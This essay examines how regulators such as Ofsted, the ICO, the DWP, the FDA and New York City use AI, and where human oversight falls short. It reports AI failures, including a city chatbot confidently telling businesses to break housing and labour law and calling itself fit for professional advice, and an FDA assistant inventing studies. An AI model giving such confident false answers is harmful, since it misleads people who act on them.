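Ofsted expects quality assurance to involve more comparison with the evidence than it did when inspectors wrote the whole draft. This is sensible because a language model can write equally smooth prose from thin notes and full ones. People with thin notes tend to write vaguely, and an experienced reviewer may notice and ask what evidence supports a paragraph. Ofsted counts consistent style among the tool's benefits, but that consistency may remove a clue that reviewers have been using.

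Reviewers have to compare the draft and the notes in both directions. Tracing each sentence of the draft back to the notes will expose "rarely", but to find the missing review, they have to start from the notes and check what happened to each important item. Ofsted says it will require "explicit validation of each section", which could mean both checks or only ticking a box.

The lead inspector is best placed to do this. They met the boy and may remember what he told them without looking it up. They may also have noticed something that is not in the notes, which the model could not use. A colleague doing quality assurance usually has only the notes and the draft, so needs more time to do the same check.

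### Saving the AI's draft and the inspector's edit separately

Inspectors must save the unedited AI text as version 1 in Ofsted's report system. Version 2 contains their edits and the sections they wrote themselves. If a home complains about a sentence, an investigator can see whether it came from the model or from the inspector.

The two versions also allow Ofsted to calculate an override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject, with almost no extra work, but the rate would be hard to interpret. If inspectors leave 90% of the sentences alone, the model may be very good or the inspectors may be skimming. Comparing the versions also would not reveal an omission that the inspector failed to notice, because the omitted material is missing from both. To find such omissions, Ofsted would have to compare a sample of finished reports with the original notes.

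Ofsted expects the live tool to run several hundred times a week. But its *Annual report and accounts 2025–26* (2026) records 5,330 regulatory inspections of children's social care settings in the year, or about 100 a week, and some of those covered fostering agencies and other services for which the assistant is not used. Either the estimate is too high or Ofsted expects several runs for each report. If inspectors can run the tool repeatedly, that leaves another gap, because they might generate four drafts, choose the one that reads best and save only that one as version 1. Saving every draft automatically would prevent this.

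Complaints offer a further check and give some idea of how well the existing process works. In 2025–26, Ofsted closed about 260 complaints about its social care work, upheld at least part of 120 of them, and changed the overall judgement in seven cases. Some of the complaints were about inspectors' conduct rather than their reports, but the figures suggest that inspections go wrong without AI too, so the fair comparison for the assistant is with reports that people write unaided. But complaints are unlikely to reveal errors like the one in the example, because the manager who missed a review has no reason to object to a report that leaves it out.

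### Twenty old cases

Ofsted first tested the assistant on invented evidence that its experts had written. It then invited 14 organisations responsible for children's homes, and some local authorities, to let it use the evidence behind reports published since April 2024. This second test covered 20 cases. Ofsted planned to try the assistant next on selected live inspections, without publishing the output.

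Old cases are useful because a person has already written a report on each one. Ofsted can list the findings in that report and see which are missing from the AI's draft. But 20 cases are too few to reliably reveal a fairly common fault. If none of the 20 drafts had a serious omission, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. The organisations that agreed to take part may also keep better records than the rest. And an inspector looking at an old case has no deadline or decision to make, so the test is weak evidence of how carefully inspectors would check a draft in an ordinary week.

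Ofsted intends to switch to better models as they become available. This is sensible, since GPT-4.1 mini is already well behind the best ones, but each switch makes earlier test results out of date. A newer model may invent less but leave out different things, so Ofsted would need to rerun the same cases after each change.

The assistant was still in development when Ofsted published its record in November 2025. The data protection assessment had found that testing was lawful but that live use would need robust safeguards, clear accountability and evidence that the tool was necessary. In July 2026, Ofsted wrote only that it had "explored" AI tools over the past year, and it planned to introduce them in the coming year. The assistant was therefore probably not in routine use by then. Any new use must also go before a committee that Ofsted set up in May 2025 to consider legal and ethical questions.

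### Models that play customers

Ofsted's inspectors can compare a draft with what they saw, but if AI also collects the evidence, there may be nobody who saw it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, tested this kind of use in a short pilot to find out whether language models could audit websites for "sludge", meaning design that makes it needlessly hard for customers to do what they want. For example, a firm might let people subscribe with one click but make them search for how to cancel.

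Staff normally do such an audit by acting as customers and clicking through the site. In the pilot, models did this instead, playing different types of consumer. The DRCF reports that they could perform many audits quickly, which would allow the FCA to look at far more firms. But they sometimes misread web pages, and needed carefully written instructions to give consistent results. The FCA concluded that people still had to check the findings for accuracy. The DRCF gives no error rate or example of a misread page, so readers cannot tell how much checking this would take.

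A model could overlook a cancel link inside a menu and report that customers have no way to cancel. An official who opens the site will probably see the link, and if the official doesn't, the firm will point it out. The opposite mistake, passing a site where many customers would fail to cancel, is harder to catch. A model that reads a page's underlying code can find a link in tiny grey print as easily as one in large black letters. It will also continue past a sixth screen or a warning about losing benefits, where customers may give up. Officials therefore need to try some of the sites that the models have passed, as well as those they have flagged.

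Newer models probably miss fewer links than the pilot's models did. But as models get better at using websites, they may simulate a confused customer less accurately, unless the developers can make them struggle where people do.

Websites also change, so an official who checks a finding a week later may see a different page. The software should therefore save an image of every screen the model processed, not just the model's description. Otherwise the official cannot tell whether the model misread the page or the page has since changed, and the regulator would have little evidence to show a firm that disputed the finding.

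Hidden fees are much easier to audit than confusing routes through a website. When the CMA's shopping agents look for hidden fees, they check whether the first price included the fee, but whether a route is confusing is partly a matter of opinion. The four DRCF regulators test AI tools by comparing their output with reference answers, and the DRCF found that this works best when the requirements are easy to put into words. Staff could prepare reference answers for hidden fees fairly quickly. Two members of staff might disagree about whether a route is confusing, and they would have to settle that before they could mark the model right or wrong.

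### Elsa at the US Food and Drug Administration

The FDA's assistant, Elsa, has a much less defined role. The FDA launched it in June 2025 to help staff, from scientific reviewers to inspectors, with reading, writing and summarising. The agency said it was already using Elsa to identify high-priority inspection targets.

The following month, CNN reported that Elsa had made up studies and misrepresented real ones. The report, which cited three current FDA employees and internal documents, was mainly about the review of medicines, not inspections. The FDA's head of AI accepted that Elsa could hallucinate, like other language models. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, said that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa. The FDA's parent department later complained that CNN had taken the agency's information out of context.

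Makary's reply deals with only part of the problem. An employee who distrusts Elsa can avoid it, but a colleague who receives a summary may not know that Elsa wrote it. Separate versions like Ofsted's would let the colleague see this. With a general assistant, staff also choose the order of work, so one person may form a view before asking for a summary and another may form one afterwards.

A summary that mentions studies from the wider scientific literature is also harder to check than one of Ofsted's drafts. Everything in an Ofsted draft should come from a single set of notes, so a reviewer knows where to look. With a study from the literature, the reviewer has to find out whether it exists, which takes a few minutes, and then read enough of it to see whether the summary is fair, which could take an afternoon.

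### Time for observation and time for checking

Regulators often justify such tools by saying inspectors will have more time to look and listen. Chris Badger, the CQC's chief inspector of adult social care, called AI "a good way to free up time for human intelligence", according to The Care Home Environment's *CQC to use AI to help cut quality statements*. He wants inspectors to spend 80% of their time on what they can observe in a care home and 20% on how the home is governed.

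The CQC may well achieve this, but it will find it hard to tell whether AI was responsible. The same reform replaces inspectors' 34 quality statements with 24 lines of enquiry, and Badger suggested that the number could fall below 20. Assessing fewer things should free up time even without AI.

Ofsted is more open about how it might use the time saved. It says that less writing could mean more time for evaluation "or more reports produced in the same amount of time". It has good reason to want more reports, because record numbers of applications to register children's homes have left it with a backlog, and every home it registers will need inspecting. A manager could easily use the saved hours to schedule another visit instead of a longer one.

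The time the tool saves depends on how much checking people do. Suppose an inspector takes five hours to write the three sections by hand and a colleague takes one hour to review them. With the assistant, the inspector spends two hours tracing the draft's sentences to the notes, one hour checking the notes for anything the draft left out and one hour rewriting. The colleague, who now has to look at the evidence too, takes two hours. The total is six hours either way, but one hour of the work has moved from the inspector to the colleague.

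If the inspector skips the tracing and the search for omissions, they save four hours instead of one. These figures are invented, and an inspector who remembers the visit well might check a draft much faster. But they show why a regulator should ask what inspectors have stopped doing when it hears of large savings. The regulator could also miss the colleague's extra hour if it asks only inspectors how much time they have saved.

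Software that linked each sentence in the draft to its source passage in the notes might cut tracing from two hours to 20 minutes. The links would not help with omissions, and somebody would still have to confirm that each passage supported the sentence linked to it.

Writing also tests an inspector's reasoning. An inspector trying to explain in a paragraph why a home is good may realise halfway through that the evidence is weak. If the draft arrives seconds after they enter the grade, they lose that test, and over the years they may lose some of the skill.

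Ofsted's other tools show that the savings are uncertain. Some of its inspectors tried AI note-taking, and an independent review of inspection and wellbeing described the early use as "clunky". Chantler-Hicks reported in *Ofsted use of AI in inspections doesn’t make the grade* that Ofsted felt the tools had created more work and decided against a wider rollout. Ofsted would not share the size of the trial, so other regulators cannot learn much from it.

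The expected benefit of the survey tool is more modest. Inspectors now skim the comments from parents or learners on the first day and often read them more closely in the evening, when they are tired. The tool can point inspectors to the main themes while they are still on the premises and can ask about them. This helps observation even if total hours stay the same. Inspectors will still read every comment, so the tool cannot save most of the reading time. The surveys in Ofsted's tests had between 24 and 316 real responses. Ofsted plans to switch off some functions when a survey has too few responses, because the model might otherwise give too much weight to a handful of comments.

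A regulator could test the claim about observation directly. Ofsted, which carries out about 100 inspections a week, could have inspectors use the writing assistant on a randomly chosen half of its children's home inspections for three months. It would separately count the hours inspectors spent in the homes, at their desks and on quality assurance, because they could save hours of writing and still spend no longer with the children. Someone who didn't know which reports had started as AI drafts would compare a sample from both halves with the original notes.

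## Sorting complaints when more arrive than staff can read

A regulator can plan how many inspections to carry out in a year, but not how many people will complain. The ICO (2025) forecast that it would receive between 45,000 and 55,000 data protection complaints in 2025/26. It received 76,743, up from 42,315 the year before, according to the ICO's *Performance overview*.

In February 2026, the ICO introduced a new way of sorting these complaints. It logs some of them "for information purposes only" and does not look into them further. Critics called this a "digital bin" (Good Law Project, *We're challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints*, 2026). The campaign group Good Law Project and the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group threatened to take the ICO to court.

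### The ICO's new framework

Case officers do this sorting by considering each complaint and comparing it with published criteria. The ICO's software creates the case but does not set its priority. *The overall approach*, the ICO's reply to a public consultation, mentions AI tools only as something the regulator may explore later. The dispute therefore shows how the volume of complaints can affect human review even when AI is not involved.

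Before the change, officers generally took complaints in the order they arrived, so a complaint about leaked medical records could wait behind hundreds about employers who had answered a letter two days late. Staff flagged some serious complaints informally, but no team had the job of looking for them. In August 2025, the oldest complaints had been waiting about 24 weeks for an officer, and an outcome then took about another 26 weeks on average.

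At the end of March 2026, the ICO had 31,321 open complaints, almost twice as many as a year earlier, according to its *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026). The open complaints were 124 days old on average. From January to March, the ICO answered 23% of complaints within 90 days, against a target of 80%.

Officers were probably already spending less time on each complaint. If the ICO received 76,743 complaints and its backlog grew by about 15,000, it must have closed roughly 62,000 during the year, compared with 35,901 the year before. Its total staff grew by only 4%. It may have moved people into complaints work, but it would have had to move a lot of them to keep the time per case the same. The new framework was not yet in force for most of that year.

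Under the ICO's *Data protection framework*, an officer is more likely to look into a complaint if the problem has caused serious harm, affected many people, or affected children or others who need extra support. The officer also considers whether people had any choice about giving the organisation their data, and whether the subject is one of the ICO's strategic priorities. The officer may stop if, for example, the organisation has already fixed the problem or seems to have obeyed the law. In its *ORG response to Consultation on the ICO’s approach*, Open Rights Group objected that terms such as "high level of harm" were vague and that the strategic priorities had no basis in law.

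The ICO has tried to clarify "harm" with examples, which the campaigners' solicitors, Mishcon de Reya, quote in their *Proposed Claim for Judicial Review* (2026). An employer causes low harm if it answers a request for data two days late, then apologises and supplies a missing document. An employer causes moderate harm if it wrongly tells another company that someone has a criminal conviction, and corrects the mistake within a month. A school causes high harm if it emails a child's medical details to all parents.

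If a woman complains that her former employer will not show her the data it holds on her, the harm may look low because the complaint concerns one person and one request. But the harm could be moderate or high if she needs the data to claim compensation before a deadline. An officer who applies the criteria correctly can still sort her complaint wrongly if she doesn't mention the deadline, and the ICO warns that it may simply log complaints that lack the information it needs.

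The ICO's framework allows a complaint of moderate harm to go forward if the harm affects many people or raises a new issue. Good Law Project slightly overstates the framework's strictness when it says the ICO shelves complaints of low or moderate harm. However, the ICO concedes that when volumes are high it may have to queue or re-sort even some high-harm complaints. According to Mishcon de Reya, the ICO's impact assessment did not estimate how many complaints it would log. When people asked the ICO to publish the number it does not investigate further, it did not commit to doing so.

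The legal dispute is about what counts as an investigation. UK data protection law requires the ICO to investigate each complaint "to the extent appropriate" and tell the complainant the outcome. In 2023, in Mr Delo's case, the Court of Appeal held that the ICO must consider every complaint but has broad discretion over whether to investigate further. It may stop once it has formed a view on how likely the organisation is to have broken the law. Mishcon de Reya argues that an officer who logs a complaint because the harm is low has not formed that view. The ICO replied that its initial screening is an investigation, and that it has "exclusive discretion" over its resources.

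The Delo judgment partly supports both sides. The ICO has wide discretion, but Mr Delo did get its view on whether the organisation had probably complied. The ICO could answer much of the objection by having the officer add a sentence on whether the law was probably broken. This would take a little longer, but it would give the complainant something to show the employer. In June 2026, the campaigners said they would watch how the ICO handled cases and sue if it kept ignoring valid complaints.

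The ICO plans to look at an organisation once the logged complaints about it pass a threshold, and it gave six in two months as an example. But it started sorting complaints first and planned to introduce the threshold later in 2026, according to the ICO's *The proposed threshold approach*. For some months it was therefore logging complaints without the system meant to use them. A fixed number would also pick out a large bank more easily than a small employer that handles all its staff's requests badly.

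### Complaints written with AI

In 2025, the ICO linked the rise in complaints it receives to people's growing awareness of their rights. Other offices also point to chatbots, which can tell people where to complain and write the complaint for them.

The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, believes that part of a steep rise in 2025 came from AI tools suggesting the office to people who wanted help. Berlin's data protection authority gave chatbots as one reason for its record year in BlnBDI's *Zahl der Datenschutzeingaben um 50 Prozent gestiegen* (2026), and heise online's *Berlin Data Protection Authority* has the detailed figures. BayLDA's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026) has Bavaria's figures, and PPC Land's *Bavaria's data watchdog hit a record 9,746 complaints in 2025* lists AI as part of the cause. heise online's *State data protection officers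 report record complaints and data breaches* covers Hesse. Financial complaints have also risen, according to FSCL, an ombudsman in New Zealand, and Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*.

| Field and place | Period | Number | Rise on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU institutions | 2025 | 3,490 complaints | 54% |
| Data protection, Berlin | 2025 | 8,436 complaints and requests for advice by November | 50% |
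| Data protection, Bavaria | 2025 | 9,746 complaints and other reports | 61% |
| Data protection, Hesse | 2025 | 6,070 complaints | 58% |
| Data protection, UK | 2025/26 | 76,743 complaints | 81% |
| Financial services, New Zealand (one ombudsman) | 2025/26 | 532 disputes investigated | 49% |
| Financial services, Australia | January to March 2026 | over 30,000 complaints | 23% |

These figures don't show how much of the rise AI caused. The German authorities also mention cheap technology and video surveillance, and the New Zealand ombudsman mentions a hard economy. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Annual report 2025 to 2026* links record demand to people feeling let down by health and government services. Cases at the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service fell from 73,700 between July and September 2024 to 46,300 in the same months of 2025, after it began charging professional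 representatives to bring them. The charge evidently reduced cases by more than any increase chatbots caused.

The number of cases to investigate can also grow more slowly than the number of complaints. Inquiries at the European Ombudsman rose by only 19% in 2025, so there were about 14 for every 100 complaints, compared with 18 the year before. Some of the extra complaints were probably about matters outside the office's remit. The office has been trying to reduce such complaints, but staff still have to read enough of each complaint to tell whether it falls within the remit.

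The complaints are also often longer. Regulation Tomorrow reported that the Financial Ombudsman Service had estimated, from a small sample, that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of the replies to its initial assessments. AI can help people make their case clearly, so staff get to the point sooner. But it can also produce needlessly long submissions that cite invented laws and past decisions, according to the Service's *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*.

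The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk* reports that a financial ombudsman in South Africa has received 150-page complaints, and that its staff have to look up the court cases they cite, even those that turn out to be fake. A chatbot can write a complaint of that length in a few minutes, but reading it takes five hours at two minutes a page.

AI can also make complaints harder to sort. An officer who judges harm from an email depends partly on how the sender describes it. A chatbot with access to the ICO's criteria may write that a late reply caused serious and continuing distress, which could well be true, while someone writing without a chatbot may say only that the reply was late. Software that ranked complaints by their wording would be at least as easy to mislead as an officer.

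*Growing Risks for Regulators in the Age of AI* (2026), by Kingsley Napley, a law firm that works for regulators, proposes a word limit for the first submission, with staff asking for more detail when they need it. This would save a lot of reading, but people may leave out an important fact. A form that asked "Is there a deadline?" would have helped the woman more than the 150 pages she got from a chatbot.

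### The DWP letter scanner

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits in the UK, already uses AI to look for urgent letters. Its software reads about 25,000 scanned documents a day that are not the department's own forms. Some give a new address or bank account, while others come from people who are thinking of suicide or living with a violent partner.

The DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a public record from November 2025, describes two tools. Software first turns scanned mail into text, including handwriting, and removes personal details. The Vulnerability Scanner then checks the text for eight kinds of vulnerability, such as suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse, and drug or alcohol misuse.

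The scanner uses a version of BART, a fairly small language model from Facebook, that was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. To check for suicide risk, the scanner can pair the letter with a statement such as "This person is thinking of suicide" and calculate how strongly the letter supports it. If the result is above a threshold the developers set, the letter goes on a daily list.

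An analytics team checks the list, which gives a reference number and a theme for each letter but no personal details. The team passes cases to the staff who handle the relevant benefit or who support vulnerable people. These staff can open the scanned letter, read it and decide whether to act.

If the scanner does not flag a letter, the second tool, Whitemail Insights, gives it one of nine labels, such as "change of address". Staff use the label to send the letter to the right team, which deals with it in the ordinary way. The DWP says the scanner adds to its existing processes and replaces none of them, and Western (2025), in *Department for Work and Pensions*, told parliament the same as a minister. So a person should still read an unflagged letter, and a missed case mainly means a delay. How serious the delay is depends on how long the ordinary route takes, but the DWP's record includes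 no figure for this.

The label could also make a missed case harder to notice. Suppose a woman writes, "Please send my post to my sister's from now on, and don't tell my husband." The scanner may find no clear statement about abuse, and the second tool may label the letter "change of address". A clerk working through a hundred address changes could update the record without looking further. Without the label, the clerk might have paused at the request not to tell her husband.

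Removing personal details protects privacy, but it may also remove clues about how urgent a letter is. The DWP takes out protected characteristics too, which in UK law include disability and pregnancy, so a letter from a pregnant woman with no money might no longer show that she is pregnant.

This technology is certainly faster than human beings, but the published tests do not show that it is more accurate. Big Issue reported that Mel Stride, then the minister in charge, said it "massively outperforms human beings". The developers used at least 15 invented letters for each theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters with personal details removed, both to adjust the tool and to test it. Even if the tool had caught all of 15 new letters on a theme, it could plausibly still miss up to 18% of similar ones. Real letters are probably harder, because people do not always say explicitly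 what is wrong.

Once the tool was live, staff reviewed its output every day and adjusted the thresholds. The DWP reports that this improved precision, the share of flagged letters that belong on the list. But precision can improve while the tool gets worse at finding people in danger. Suppose 250 of the day's 25,000 letters come from people in danger, and the tool flags 225 of them along with 500 others. Staff see that most of the 725 flagged letters are false alarms, so they raise the threshold. The list shrinks to 400 letters, of which 200 are from people in danger, and precision rises from 31% to 50%. The tool now misses 50 people instead of 25, but staff who check only the list can't see the increase.

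The DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a similar tool for online messages from Universal Credit claimants. The tool handles two million messages a month, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025). Experienced case managers used to flag urgent messages by hand, which took more than 24 hours. Staff can still add flags, and the developers can use these flags when they retrain the model. The department can then learn from missed cases if somebody reads the unflagged messages closely enough to find them.

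### How a queue becomes a refusal

When an office has too few staff, they may never read the complaints that software marks as low priority. Suppose 100 complaints arrive each working day and staff can read 80. Software marks each as high, medium or low priority, and staff always take the highest first. If it marks 20 a day as low, staff never reach those, because each day's 80 high and medium complaints take up all their time. For the people who sent the other 20, the result is the same as if staff had refused to look at them.

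If only 80 complaints arrived each day, the label would affect only the order in which staff read them. An increase in complaints alone can therefore turn the label into a final decision without anyone's approval, and managers may not notice the change.

Once staff stop reaching the low-priority complaints, they miss the urgent ones that the software has put there by mistake. Some people will follow up on their complaints, and the ICO saw a significant rise in requests to speed up cases as its backlog grew. But following up takes time, confidence and sometimes a safe place to phone from, so it tends to correct mistakes for the people who need the least help. To find the other urgent complaints, the office has to open a sample of low-priority files.

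The ICO's log is better than a silent queue in this respect because the complainant learns the outcome and can ask for a review, adding facts such as the deadline she forgot to mention. A reviewing officer replies within 30 days.

Defenders of triage can fairly reply that any office with a backlog has to put complaints in some order, and that first come, first served also harms people. In the office that can read 80 complaints a day, 1,200 would be waiting after 60 working days. A new complaint would then wait about 15 working days, even if it came from somebody in danger. With sorting, staff could read it on the day it arrived. The ICO's old system delayed serious cases for this reason.

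This is a good argument for sorting complaints, but not for leaving the bottom 20 unanswered. The office could raise a complaint's priority as it gets older, much as the CQC does with services it has not rated recently. But while 100 complaints arrive and staff can read only 80, this only spreads the delay across more complaints. The office needs more staff, less work per complaint or fewer complaints. The Financial Ombudsman Service reduced the number it received by charging professional representatives. If the office can't make any of these changes, it will end up turning some people away, and it should tell them so.

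### Which outcomes need a person

A person should decide whether to close a complaint. That includes logging it for information, rejecting it as outside the office's remit or merging it with a supposed duplicate, because each can end the matter for the sender. Kingsley Napley expects regulators to need AI that identifies duplicate or low-priority concerns "before a human ever sees them". Grouping such complaints does little harm as long as staff then read them. Two complaints about the same care home may look like duplicates even though only the second mentions an injury.

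A person also needs to make any decision not to investigate, which would take less staff time than it may seem. The ICO received about 7,560 complaints a month in early 2026. Spending ten minutes reading each one would take 1,260 hours a month, the work of about nine full-time officers in an organisation of 1,050 people. Fully investigating every complaint would take far longer. But ten minutes is not enough to read a 150-page complaint, which is a good reason to set a word limit.

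When a complaint suggests danger, software should be able to move it to the top of the pile without staff approval, because checking a false alarm takes only a few minutes. A person then reads the complaint and decides what to do. Only a person should move a complaint down into a pile that staff may never reach.

Software can do much of the remaining sorting without a person approving each case. It can acknowledge a complaint, suggest a subject, choose a team and order a pile that staff will finish within a day or two. If a complaint reaches the wrong team, that team can pass it on, with a day's delay for the sender. Managers should track the age of the oldest unread complaint in each pile. When it grows from days to weeks, the ordering has begun to determine which complaints get dealt with, and a person needs to check those at the bottom.

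## Answering enquiries: New York City's business chatbot

Staff can look at a complaint while it waits in a queue, but a chatbot answers an enquiry in seconds, and the person who asked may act on the answer the same day. New York City ran such a chatbot for more than two years. Journalists and auditors both tested it, and their reports describe in unusual detail how it failed.

### Wrong answers about the law

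The city launched the chatbot in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, a website meant to bring city services together. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI services and drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses. The city promised help with "compliance with codes and regulations" and avoiding fines, which invited people to ask the chatbot what the law required of them.

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, tested the chatbot for *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, published in March 2024. Its reporters asked questions that a landlord or small business owner might ask and compared the answers with the law. Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC, a legal aid organisation, then ran her own test and found more errors, including the one about lockouts.

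| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or their family lives |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, since 2020 |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Are there rules on telling staff about schedule changes? | No | Yes |
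| Can a funeral home conceal its prices? | Yes | No |
| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not a tenant who has lived there for 30 days |

The chatbot was also inconsistent. One reporter got the right answer about vouchers, but when ten of The Markup's staff each asked the same question, all ten got a wrong answer. A tester who asked only once could have got the right answer and missed the problem. Rarer errors are even harder to find. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in ten, asking it ten times gives only about a 65% chance of seeing the error.

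The Markup could not tell whether anyone had acted on a wrong answer. If a landlord did, a tenant lost a flat without ever having seen the conversation with the chatbot.

### Warnings, an audit and a shutdown

At a public panel that March, the city's commissioner for small businesses had praised the chatbot and mentioned a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). After the investigation, Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city added a more prominent warning to check the answers and not use them as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked, the chatbot answered that it was suitable for professional business advice.

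A warning like this offers little protection. People ask because they don't know the rule, so they can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. They can check an answer only by reading the official pages, which the chatbot was supposed to save them from doing, and the chatbot often didn't link to those pages.

The city also corrected some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. It later widened the range again, adding general city services in March 2025. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that by that summer the chatbot was not answering some questions it should have. The city's technology office had reviewed 48 questions within the chatbot's remit, and the chatbot had failed to answer 23 of them. When the auditors asked how a business should dispose of its rubbish,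 the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response, which the auditors thought might disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English.

The technology office maintained that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors recalculated the figure using all the questions people had asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The two sides also disagreed about user ratings. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August, but only 70 rated the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of raters were dissatisfied, while the office put negative feedback at about 2% of all responses.

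Neither figure measures quality well. The office's figure counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied, and the auditors' figure may exaggerate the problem because annoyed people are probably more likely to leave a rating. Ratings also miss the most dangerous errors, because users can be pleased with a wrong answer, as a restaurant owner who wanted to stop taking cash would have been when told that this was legal.

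Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said it was costing around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Other city agencies still use AI. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability was supposed to start evaluating their tools and taking public complaints by June, but in July there was no sign that the office existed, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

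### Oversight when nobody approves the answer

A person could in theory approve each answer before the user sees it, but services don't do this because it would slow replies and take too many staff. The UK government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, answers in 10.7 seconds on average. Some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and research suggests that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions, according to the press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*. Checking 50,000 answers a day at two minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, the work of more than 200 people. Users would wait much longer for a reply, and checking might save staff little time compared with answering the questions themselves.

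People therefore have to do their checking before or after the conversation. The Government Digital Service, which built GOV.UK Chat, explains its approach in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The chatbot may use only guidance published on the government's website. Software sorts questions by type, so a request for personal advice gets a different response from a question about a rule. One automated filter blocks inappropriate questions, and another checks each answer before the user sees it. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer.

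Staff and outside specialists test the chatbot by trying to provoke bad answers, and subject experts read conversation logs and score the answers. Once the chatbot is live, software flags possible problems for a person to review. No one checks each answer before it is sent, but people decide which topics the chatbot may cover and whether it is good enough to release.

GOV.UK Chat's published results are fairly good. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, and the chatbot now answers 88% of questions within its scope, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). All 508 attempts by users to trick it into giving an inappropriate response during the pilots failed. If the 90% applies only to the questions it answers, then out of 100 questions within its scope, about 79 get an accurate answer, nine get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.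 People who get no answer know that they need to look elsewhere, but those who get an inaccurate one don't. Many of the inaccurate answers are incomplete rather than false.

An average across all topics can also hide a weak one. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a small test by LITRG, a UK group that explains tax to people on low incomes. The test found lower accuracy on tax than the government's 90% figure. When testers asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot wrongly ruled out capital gains tax. They also asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter fuel payment. The answer began with a confident "No", but another £3,000 of income would have put that person over the £35,000 limit. The chatbot then suggested checking the limit, but people who read only the first line would miss that advice.

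Tax was one of the most popular subjects in early trials. A service like this should publish its accuracy for each subject and switch off any subject that falls below a minimum. The minimum should be higher where a wrong answer could lead someone to break the law or lose money. Before release, testers need to ask each important question many times, with different wording and spelling mistakes. The ODI, a UK data institute, has released test questions about UK government services that other organisations can use.

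After release, someone who knows the law should read a random sample of conversations as well as those that users or software have flagged. If the chatbot is 90% accurate, a sample of 200 will contain about 20 inaccurate answers and will measure accuracy to within about four percentage points. New York's chatbot was receiving only about 35 questions a day in the summer of 2025, so one employee spending five minutes on each could have read every conversation in about three hours a day.

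Reading conversations afterwards mostly helps people who ask later. To help the person who got the wrong answer, the service needs a way to contact them. GOV.UK Chat requires people to sign in, so it could in principle send corrections, but an anonymous chatbot can't.

### Who answers for a wrong statement

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot, customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked two flights at full price. The airline refused a refund because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

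In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

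The decision is a weak precedent, even for companies, but its point about responsibility should apply equally to public bodies, because a city can hardly claim that a chatbot on its own website is a separate entity.

It is less clear whether a public body would have to pay. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the statement was misleading and negligent, and that he had reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal based the duty of care on the "commercial relationship" between a company and its customer, but a shopkeeper who asks a city about the law isn't buying anything. New York could also have argued that its warnings made it unreasonable for anyone to rely on the answers.

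Compensation also would not solve the whole problem. Air Canada could put matters right with a refund, but a public body generally can't suspend a law by describing it wrongly. A landlord who turned away a tenant on the chatbot's advice would still have discriminated. LITRG similarly warns UK taxpayers that they remain responsible for following the tax rules whatever the chatbot tells them.

Regulators can still treat people fairly by promising to take a wrong answer into account when deciding on a penalty, and by letting users download a copy of the conversation to prove what the answer was. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and LITRG advises users of GOV.UK Chat to do the same. New York's chatbot page said the city would generally delete the data within 30 days, which could be long before an inspector found the violation.

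### A guaranteed route to a person

Some people will need a member of staff however good the chatbot is. In the GOV.UK pilots, some users wanted an adviser who could see their personal information. The chatbot could not transfer them, and the Government Digital Service described transfer within the same conversation as a longer-term aim. The UK government has promised to keep its helplines, but someone who gives up on the chatbot and calls one has to explain the problem again.

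A California Assembly committee called the endless loop of automated replies "chatbot purgatory" and considered it especially harmful for people with problems involving legal rights, disputed debts or healthcare. Elliott Advocacy's *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* accepts that machines are faster at simple tasks such as changing an address, but argues that people need somebody with the authority to make a decision when the machine gets something wrong. It also argues that companies now leave customers to bear the consequences of these loops. The argument is stronger for regulators, because a business owner can't switch to another regulator the way an unhappy customer can often switch companies.

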